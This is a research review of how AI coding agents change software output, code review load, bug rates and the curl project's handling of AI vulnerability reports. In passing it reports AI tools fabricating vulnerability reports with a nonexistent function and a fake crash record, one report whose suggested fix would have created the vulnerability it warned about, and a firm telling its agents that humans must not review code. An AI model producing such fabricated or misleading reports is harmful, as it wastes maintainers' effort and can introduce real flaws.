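Companies' own systems record every commit, comment and approval for hundreds of thousands of developers, including the time spent waiting for a reviewer, which METR's first trial left out. But firms and developers chose when to start using AI rather than being assigned it at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

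### Firms before and after they adopt agents

The largest study of firms uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for managers to track their engineering teams. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Chen and Stratton follow about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data cover code, calendars, staff records, use of AI tools, and tasks in programs such as Jira, so the researchers can see when a team finished a piece of work as well as how much code it wrote.

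Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to agents everything else that changed in the same period. Suppose two firms each open 100 pull requests a month before either adopts agents, and one adopts them in March and the other in September. By June the first opens 130 a month and the second 107. The second firm's increase of 7 is an estimate of what would have happened without agents, so the estimated effect is 23 pull requests a month. The study in effect averages many such comparisons.

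The method assumes that the two firms would have grown similarly without agents. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they began a big push for new features, or if they rewrote their review rules in the same month they bought the agents.

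Each firm has a single adoption date that applies to all its developers. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from its first business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, however many of its developers used it. If half a firm's developers use agents and write 60% more code, the firm's total rises by 30%. The estimates therefore describe the effect of agents on a whole firm and understate the change for a developer who uses them all day.

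In the August version, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests after agents arrived. Earlier assistants had raised pull requests by about 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Finished work did not rise significantly after the arrival of either agents or the earlier assistants. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by issues, which count as resolved once the code is in use, and by resolved epics, which are whole projects or features. For agents, they can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had become bigger.

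Employment did not change significantly either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so they could have missed a moderate cut in engineering jobs.

The missing output seems to be held up in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49%. Reviewers asked for changes to 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% after. The pull requests were no larger than before.

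On those averages, a firm that used to open 100 pull requests a month would now open roughly 123. The number needing no revision would rise only 6%, from 87 to about 92, while the number sent back would rise from 13 to 31. Most of those 31 presumably get merged eventually, but only after someone repairs them and a reviewer looks at them again.

### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The figures cover 655 firms and run to August 2026.

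| Change after agents arrive | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% (time to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

The November estimate for finished work is higher than the largest increase that the August version allowed. This may be due to the different set of firms or the five extra months of data, during which agents improved. "More code but no more finished work" is no longer a safe summary of the study, although finished work still grew much less than code did.

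The revision also has the most direct evidence on how developers' work is changing. It estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. For a developer who used to spend 24 hours a week coding and 6 reviewing, that would mean about 18.6 hours of coding and 8.6 of reviewing. The shift is in the direction predicted for automation, but this developer would still spend more than twice as long coding as reviewing. Some of the coding hours must now go to repairing agents' work, but the two totals don't show how many.

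According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many of its staff understand each part of the system. Hiring reviewers may not help much, because a new employee needs months to gain that understanding.

Chen and Stratton also simulate software output to 2031. If review keeps its present pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times today's level. These are model results, not forecasts, and the gap between them reflects the same weak-link reasoning as the production-line model. Woodruff worries about how managers will read the larger number. A firm can cut its approval times with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving code that nobody has understood, and the two look the same on a manager's dashboard.

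### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

In public projects, the gains from AI tools shrink even more between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that using every generation of AI tool raises a developer's commits by 180%, the number of projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

The researchers matched each developer who started using a tool with one who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks. Matching on a day of activity matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy and their output would have been high anyway. Taking the comparison from a year earlier matters because by 2025 many developers used AI without leaving any public trace, so a developer who seemed not to use it might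 well have been using it.

With this choice, anything else that made developers more productive between the two years counts as an effect of the tool. To see how far the method could mislead, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two products without AI. They found that GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. The estimated effect of Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, was 23%, some of which may be a real benefit. The estimate for agents that work under a developer's supervision was 109%, so enthusiasm and good timing can explain only a modest part of it.

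Even so, the 180% does not mean that a typical professional now writes nearly three times as much. It is the sum of separate estimates for autocomplete (36%), supervised agents (109%) and autonomous agents (34%), and the autocomplete estimate comes from a different group of people in 2022. It also averages each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. This partly explains why Chen and Stratton found only 20% more commits at firms, where most developers are active professionals and not all of them use the tools.

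The 30% increase in releases combines 10% for autocomplete and 20% for supervised agents. It includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Pipeline Mag cites a working-paper version with more than 500,000 developers, in which commits rise by 240% and releases still rise by 30%.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

The elasticity of substitution in the production-line model measures how easily extra code makes up for missing human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete affects only the first stage, the writing of lines, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages between. They started from the measured 228% rise in lines of code, applied the pass-through formula stage by stage with different values of θ and σ, and kept the pair whose predictions came closest to the measurements,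 θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The right-hand column of the table shows the formula's predictions with those values.

| Stage | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

A higher θ preserves more of the gain at every stage, while a low σ concentrates the loss at the first stage after the gain, as happened here, where 228% became 51% in one step. If θ is 0.75 instead of the 0.5 used for illustration earlier, the next stage can gain at most 59% from unlimited code, instead of 26%.

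The fit is fairly good, but two adjustable numbers can fit five points even if the theory is wrong, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. It also doesn't isolate the effect of code review. With supervised agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so most of the gain disappeared before there was a pull request to review. Some of the increase in lines probably didn't reflect more work done, since agents are known to write wordier code. Developers also had to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and discard what didn't work.

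The gain can also shrink after review. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing new versions, argues that studies attributing the loss to review leave out finished changes that have not yet been released. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the GitHub figures don't contradict it. Released software can also go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month by April 2026, at least twice as many as in early 2025, yet total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

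### Growing changes at Meta

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% over a year, and that agents accounted for over 80% of that growth. The average change that a person merged also had 105.9% more lines. These figures imply that each developer was sending roughly three times as many lines to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The paper presents Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically, so they had a reason to stress the backlog.

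Meta's code changes got larger, but those in Chen and Stratton's August data did not. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, also reports growth, with a 64% rise in the median size of a pull request. The size of a change matters a good deal to reviewers. Salesforce engineers describe AI-written pull requests that mix server code, settings, tests and the user interface, so the reviewer has to infer the purpose from disconnected pieces. As changes grow, reviewers spend more time moving between files than thinking about what the code does.

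These approval times don't measure how long anyone spent reading, since a pull request can wait two days for a ten-minute look. When Meta (2022) set out to speed up its reviews, before agents existed, it tracked both "Time In Review" and "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. If both fell together, reviewers might be approving code without reading it. Eyeball Time is much closer to review load, but the recent studies rely mostly on Time In Review.

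### Agent-written pull requests in open-source projects

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests in public projects. At Jellyfish's customers, by contrast, reviewers became slower and asked for more. A person who works alone on a public project has no colleague to wait for, and can read an agent's change without leaving a record.

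Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular GitHub projects. In 28.3% of cases, somebody merged the change within a minute. These changes were smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines against 104 for the rest, and Dao and colleagues take the fast merges as evidence that agents excel at narrow tasks. But a fast merge doesn't show that the code was right, and almost all of these merges involved one product.

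| Agent | Pull requests | Merged within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 42.9% |
| Claude | 523 | 2.9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 1.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 5,017 | 0.1% |

Codex accounts for about 98% of the instant merges. Its users may have looked at the result in Codex's own interface and opened the pull request only once they had decided to accept it. That is more likely than Codex having been forty times as good as Devin, and it would mean GitHub has no record of the review. Some users may also have merged without looking, and the data can't distinguish these merges from the reviewed ones.

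Dao and colleagues also trained a model to predict, when an agent submits a pull request, whether it will be among the 20% that attract the most reviews and comments. The model uses simple features such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types and the length of the description. Given one random pull request from this group and one from the rest, it ranks the first higher 96% of the time, or 83% in projects it was not trained on. The 20% of pull requests it ranks highest include 69% of the group. A model that used only the description's wording did barely better than chance.

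The model predicts how much discussion a change will cause, not whether the code is wrong. This is useful for planning a reviewer's day, but it does not let people skip checking, because a short change with a serious error may attract no comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used the same collection of pull requests and was less successful at predicting effort. Facts known at submission explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments or the time to merge, which seem to depend heavily on who is available and how each team works.

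Rejection is an equally rough measure of error. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. The rest included cases where somebody else had already solved the problem.

### Bug reports, incidents and reverted changes

If reviewers are working harder, they may be keeping faulty code from users, and the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper is consistent with that. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. With 35.7% more pull requests, that means about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request. Two days before he wrote about the revision, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that teams with AI ship more software and that it breaks more often. He withdrew that claim for these firms.

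Vendors' records often look worse. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, reported 9% more bugs per developer in organizations that adopted AI heavily, along with 98% more pull requests. That works out to about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, so whether quality rose or fell depends on whether bugs are counted per developer or per pull request. Customers who encounter the bugs care about the total, while a manager comparing agents with people may care more about the rate per pull request.

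Errors can also be counted by incidents, which are failures serious enough to disrupt a live service, or by reverts, which remove a change after it has been merged. In the online shop, a refund page that rounds tax wrongly might bring in dozens of bug reports without causing an incident, and the team would probably fix it with another small change instead of a revert. If a change stops all payments for ten minutes, it causes an incident and engineers revert it, but they may be too busy to file a bug report. A security hole that nobody has noticed appears in none of these counts. A team may also revert good code because the marketing department wants to launch later.

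Adams and colleagues report that changes handled by Meta's automatic system had a third of the revert rate of other changes, but only a fiftieth of the incident rate. The system admits changes partly based on a score that predicts incidents, so it selects against incidents much more strongly than against reverts. Neither ratio measures the quality of an average agent-written change.

Chen and Stratton's data don't include incident records, so outages could have increased even though bug reports stayed stable. One engineer they interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. Errors that get past review can also take months to surface, and firms that adopted agents in 2026 have had little time to find them.

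A company that sells analytics has a commercial interest in reporting either large gains or hidden problems from AI, because both give customers a reason to measure its effects. Jellyfish has described its customers' results more favorably than Chen and Stratton do. Platform Engineering (2026) summarizes a talk by Jellyfish's head of research, covering 20 million pull requests, which described roughly twofold gains at teams with high AI adoption. Those teams may have been improving anyway, which is the problem that Chen and Stratton's design tries to solve. Jellyfish checked Chen and Stratton's manuscript for proprietary information but did not review its scientific content.

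The firms in the sample may also be better run than most, since, as Woodruff points out, companies that pay to measure their engineering are presumably more disciplined. Osmani notes that the most alarming numbers come mainly from large enterprises and overwhelmed open-source maintainers, and have little relevance to someone building a small program alone.

### More code, worse code or stricter rules

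Review could take longer because reviewers have more to read, because the drafts are worse, or because firms have tightened their rules. The claim about buying the strongest model depends on which of these causes matters most.

Volume alone could account for the longer wait. For a single reviewer whose work arrives at random, a standard formula puts the average time from submission to approval at

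s / (1 − u)

where s is the time one review takes and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill. A reviewer who is busy 60% of the time has an average of 2.5s. If 23% more pull requests arrive, u rises to about 74% and the average to 3.8s, which is 53% longer. That is slightly more than the 49% increase in the August version, without any change in the quality of the code. The formula ignores the extra reviewing that firms did, which would shorten the wait.

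If "review labor" means hours of work, the November figures also suggest that most of the extra review load came from the number of changes rather than the difficulty of each one. Review labor rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, which would mean people spent only about 6% more time on each pull request, although approval took 56% longer.

Reviewers also asked for changes nearly twice as often, which a longer queue doesn't explain. If anything, overloaded reviewers might be expected to approve more code without changes. Because the pull requests were no larger, Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair. That seems likely to be part of the reason, given how often maintainers rejected agents' code in METR's test. Repeated revisions would also lengthen the review, because the pull request stays open while somebody fixes it.

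But stricter rules could produce the same pattern. The engineer who described the outages said that the firm now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. On that engineer's project, only one person could approve it, and that person reviewed code about once a week. Even flawless code would wait for days, and a senior reviewer may well ask for more changes than a colleague would have. The 21 interviews are too few to show how common such rules are. The rules are also partly a result of bad code, since this firm introduced its rule because of outages.

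Researchers with access to a firm's data could better separate these explanations by tracking its hand-written and agent-written changes over time. If crowded queues are the cause, both kinds of change should wait longer. If the agents' drafts are worse, reviewers should send back more of them but no more of the hand-written changes. A new rule for AI-written code would also affect only the agents' changes, but its effect would begin on the date the rule was introduced. Draft quality should instead shift when a new model comes out.

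A stronger model would help where drafts are poor, and it might eventually persuade a firm to relax its review rules. It could also make a crowded review queue longer. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, and found that the tool's effect on the number of commits they made rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 replaced the previous model in late 2025. Each commit may have needed less repair than before, but there were many more to review.

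## Surveys and case reports: who does the checking

Company records show that reviews take longer, but they don't show whether an author read the code before sending it or what the reviewer was looking for. Researchers have to ask people about those things. The answers are good evidence about how people work and what frustrates them, but much weaker evidence about quantities such as time saved. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

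### Reviewers at one large company

The most detailed answers come from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They studied a large, unnamed software company. (Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research as an intern there.) They interviewed 24 developers, most of them among the busiest reviewers in two big repositories. In July and August 2026, they also sent a survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 answered. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

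Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools caught small faults and left them free to think about design. Others had too much to read and had to choose what to review.

Reviewers also put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem (56% agreed and 15% disagreed). Teams used to settle more of this before anyone wrote code. Agents can now try out a design so quickly that some developers skip the discussion and submit the attempt. The reviewer may then be the first colleague to ask whether the feature should exist. In the first section's formula, some of the time spent specifying a task has become time spent checking it.

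The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common since AI began writing code.

| Problem for the reviewer | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
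| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of code changes have apparently improved while authors' understanding of the code has got worse. That makes sense if an agent writes both the code and the description, because the author can then submit a thorough explanation without having read it. One interviewee would ask an author why the code worked a certain way and be told that the AI had done it and the author had left it like that. Another coached an author's agent through review comments until it was clear that the agent couldn't do the job. In cases like these, the reviewer is the first person to read the code, although review is supposed to provide a second reader.

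The team behind an email product merged a subtly incorrect change into the main version. The change fixed the intended problem but broke the way people view their mail 99% of the time, which the team noticed only after the merge. Interviewees said such changes often pass their tests, so only someone who knows the product well can see what they will break.

Reviewers have also lost the option of reading a trusted colleague's code less closely, because they can no longer tell how much of it the colleague wrote or checked. One interviewee said every pull request needs the scrutiny that an intern's work would get. Suppose a reviewer used to spend 20 minutes on each of half the changes and five minutes on each of the rest. If every change now takes 20 minutes, review time rises by 60% for the same number of pull requests.

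Respondents who used AI to review code reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and most of them said it made their reviews better and faster. The most likely reason for the extra trouble is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. AI review may therefore still save time, but it hasn't saved enough to clear the backlog.

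Asked to pick the two most helpful changes to working practices, 27% of respondents chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. Respondents preferred having the author do more of the work to spreading it among more reviewers. That could save time, since the author knows what the change was for, but Newman and colleagues measured which practices people found helpful, not whether those practices worked.

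The percentages may be biased because only 9% of those invited responded. For example, if 40% of a company's reviewers found it harder to keep up, and they were twice as likely to respond as the others, the survey would report 57%, close to the 56% it actually reported. Each row of the table is also based on roughly 240 to 320 answers rather than 2,590, and respondents were comparing the present with their memory of the past. The direction of the larger differences is therefore more reliable than their size.

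### Changes that arrive without an owner

In public projects, the person who submits a change may be a stranger who never returns. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer takes on when a change looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear.

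One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In the online shop, for example, a stranger might submit a refund fix that passes every test. The reviewer still has to find out whether shipping should be refunded, because that isn't in the description, and set up a partial refund, because nobody has tried one. Even if the code is entirely correct, nobody can know that until these checks are done. If the stranger doesn't answer questions, the reviewer will also have to fix whatever breaks later.

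Rahman and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it passed its automatic tests, first for human-written changes and then for AI-written ones.

| Type of change | Willing if a person wrote it | Willing if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
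| Performance improvements | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Answers about AI-written and human-written code differ most for reorganized code. Whoever reorganizes code claims that its behavior hasn't changed, and passing tests can't fully confirm that. Hardly any respondents would skip the explanation for security-sensitive code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The measured differences are probably larger than the real ones, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

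People may also act differently from how they say they would. In the experiment behind *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code after seeing each submitter's name, photograph and role. The submitter's seniority affected the reviews, but disclosing that the submitter had used AI did not.

Some reviewers have started refusing the extra work. Their most common reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written change were a vague, generic description (64.9%), a very large change that nobody had split up (51%) and missing tests (51%). Few rejected AI-written code on principle. If a newcomer seemed to be submitting AI output and moving on, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before they reviewed it, and only 12.6% would close apparently unedited AI output.

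A well-written description used to suggest that somebody had thought about the problem, but an agent can now produce one in seconds. Among respondents, 82.4% rated how a newcomer replied to feedback as highly influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Asking the contributor a question is an easy way to test whether anyone understands the code, although the contributor can pass the question on to the agent.

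Rahman and colleagues recruited reviewers from selected open-source projects and through LinkedIn, so their percentages don't describe developers in general. Vague descriptions were a leading complaint in their survey but had become less of a problem at Newman's company. Both findings can be true, because colleagues who keep working together have a reason to write clear descriptions.

### Surveys from companies with something to sell

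Larger industry surveys also describe review as a bottleneck, and most come from companies that benefit from the finding. *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), from LeadDev, a publisher and conference organizer for engineering managers, calls manual review the bottleneck. According to LeadDev's survey, 57% of organizations require a person to review all AI-generated code. The article that gives this figure quotes an executive at Harness, which sells tools for releasing software.

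At the opposite extreme, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted by Newman and colleagues).

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code, while only 48% always check it. Sonar, which sells tools that check code, warned of a "verification bottleneck" when it announced the results. Software teams don't fully trust human-written code either, which is why they have code review, so the 96% would be more informative alongside a figure for trust in colleagues' code.

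The 48% matters more, because it means about half of these developers sometimes pass on AI-written code without checking it. This is consistent with the accounts of Newman's interviewees, who had met authors who hadn't read their own changes. Skipping the check isn't necessarily careless if errors are rare or easy to fix. But a developer who skips it because a colleague will review the change anyway just shifts the work to that colleague.

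In a survey by the venture capital firm Madrona, described in *On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026), 57% of product and engineering leaders said the bottleneck had moved to the queue for code review, and 49% named unclear requirements. Many of these answers must be impressions, since 63% of respondents relied mainly on anecdotes and their team's mood to judge what AI was doing for them.

The best-known survey of programmers, by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, is mainly useful as a baseline. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports 49,009 responses, collected in May and June 2025, when agents were new. Between 2024 and 2025, the share using or planning to use AI rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of its code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Respondents choose to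 take part and may not be representative, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

### curl: from false reports to too many good ones

The case of curl shows what can happen to reviewers when AI output improves. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks. It has many billions of installations, and a small group maintains it. Anyone can send the maintainers a report of a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. They are checking claims about their code rather than changes to it, but the workload problem is similar because a report takes minutes to generate and much longer to assess.

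Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Slides from his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe one of the worst AI reports, which named a function that doesn't exist and included a made-up crash record.

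The maintainers tried to discourage such reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, they added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. In early 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities.

Then the reports got better, even as their number kept growing. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. He told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se that better tools were the main reason.

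| Period | Reports received | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% genuine vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | much higher than before |
| A bad week in October 2026 | about 10 a day | few false reports |

Stenberg says in his slides that assessing a report takes hours to days. Better reports take longer to assess, but the repair is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. Even at three hours each, two reports a week take six hours, and ten a day take 210 hours a week, or more than five full-time jobs.

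The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg says in a blog post that they felt relief within days and returned to reviewing new features and working on neglected code. By October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he was describing the key maintainers as overloaded. Since October 26, the project has asked people to submit less serious reports publicly so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that public reporting doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the faults.

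AI-assisted changes to curl's code were also rising steeply. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting every contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

The latest account is more favorable about accuracy. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real flaws, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities, as claimed. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. After dozens of accurate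 reports, a maintainer could easily have trusted this one and accepted the fix.

Some of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyze an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved. Many were theoretical problems that no user had encountered, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the program if the findings stayed so trivial.

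Better models made the reports to curl more accurate, and the maintainers ended up with more checking to do. The number of reports also depends on how many people run these tools, so better models aren't the only cause. Because curl is about 30 years old, many of the faults must be in code that people wrote, so much of the work isn't cleaning up after AI. Fixing the serious faults makes curl's users safer. The burden arises because reporters decide how many reports to generate, while the maintainers have to assess them.

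### When AI does most of the writing

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct agents and review their work instead of writing code line by line. Other companies describe the same change. Spotify's co-chief executive said the company's top developers had not written a line of code between December and February 2026, LeadDev reports.

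According to the filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. So people at Anthropic can't be reading most of this code the way they used to. They may be relying on tests, AI reviewers and samples, or much of the extra code may be disposable. Anthropic sells Claude and wrote the filing for investors, and a share of code is weak evidence of hours worked. Still, Anthropic is a clear example of a firm where writing code has become a small part of the job and reviewers can't read everything.

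A mathematical result from November 2026 shows the same division of labor on a much smaller scale. Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. An example of such a tree is the cheapest set of cable links that connects 1,000 towns, given the price of every possible link. Their algorithm makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links, which solves a problem that had been open for decades.

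The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes a team's statement that the main ideas in its work were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The team's own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Simplifying is a form of checking too, because it makes the argument quicker for every later reader to check. A developer who cuts an agent's 2,000 lines of code to 400 before asking for a review saves reviewers time in a similar way.

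Unlike most software teams, the researchers had a problem that could be stated in a sentence, and nobody disputed what would count as a solution, so they could put nearly all their effort into checking whether the answer was right. A reviewer of the shop's refund code also has to work out what the code should do. Checking the algorithm still took people who knew the field well enough to follow the proof.

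### Senior reviewers and junior developers

Experienced people often do the checking, but the evidence that AI has shifted more of it onto them is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. Newman's interviewees, who had a median of 14 years' experience, described code authors who ignored comments and repeated mistakes. But survey respondents, who had a median of ten years, said both problems had become less common. The people who review the most may therefore run into these problems more than others do. However, Newman and colleagues chose the interviewees for their heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly.

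Junior people also review code, and about a third of Rahman's respondents had three years of review experience or less. They were about as likely as more experienced reviewers to want more explanation for AI-written changes. Neither survey tracked review hours by experience before and after a firm adopted agents, so they don't show whether senior people now do more of the reviewing.

Juniors appear to be losing some of the teaching that came with code review. At Newman's company, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. If an author pastes a reviewer's explanation of why a function should work differently into an agent, the code improves but the author may learn nothing. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

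Some of Rahman's respondents have stopped writing long explanations in response to what looks like unedited AI output. They still teach people who show some effort, so a junior developer who uses AI carefully but doesn't show it might miss out on help.

This would be a smaller loss if review were mainly a way to find bugs. Research at Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic and that their main value lies in spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites the first finding in arguing that coding agents have made human inspection unnecessary. A firm that drops human review because agents find more bugs would need another way to spread knowledge. At Newman's company, 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for helping them understand the codebase, while 38% disagreed.

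Catalini and colleagues' model predicts an eventual shortage of experienced reviewers if juniors stop getting practice. It is too early to test that. Only 8% of Newman's respondents had started reviewing after AI began writing code, too few to show whether they are learning the system as well as their predecessors did.

Fewer juniors may also be getting hired, though the evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Banque de France (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late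 2022, but that their total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

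## Trials of automated checking

Software teams could respond to overloaded reviewers by automating the checking too. This is a serious objection to the prediction that people will spend their time on AI systems' mistakes, because nothing in the argument requires the checker to be a person. People have to read every draft only because nothing reliably marks the wrong ones, and a separate automated checker could do that. The checker would have to be fairly good, because in the first section's example, relying on marks saved time only if they covered more than 60% of the errors.

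### AI code reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and posts comments on it, as a colleague would. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how many bugs such reviewers catch. They took 174 bugs that open-source Python projects had eventually fixed and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave those pull requests to nine AI reviewers, and three AI judges decided whether any comment identified the bug.

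The best systems found about a third of the bugs overall, and 46% and 49% of the high-severity ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that rates a reviewer by how sensible its comments seem could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches. The systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, so current reviewers may do better. On the other hand, the bugs came from SWE-bench, and some models have memorized fixes from that collection.

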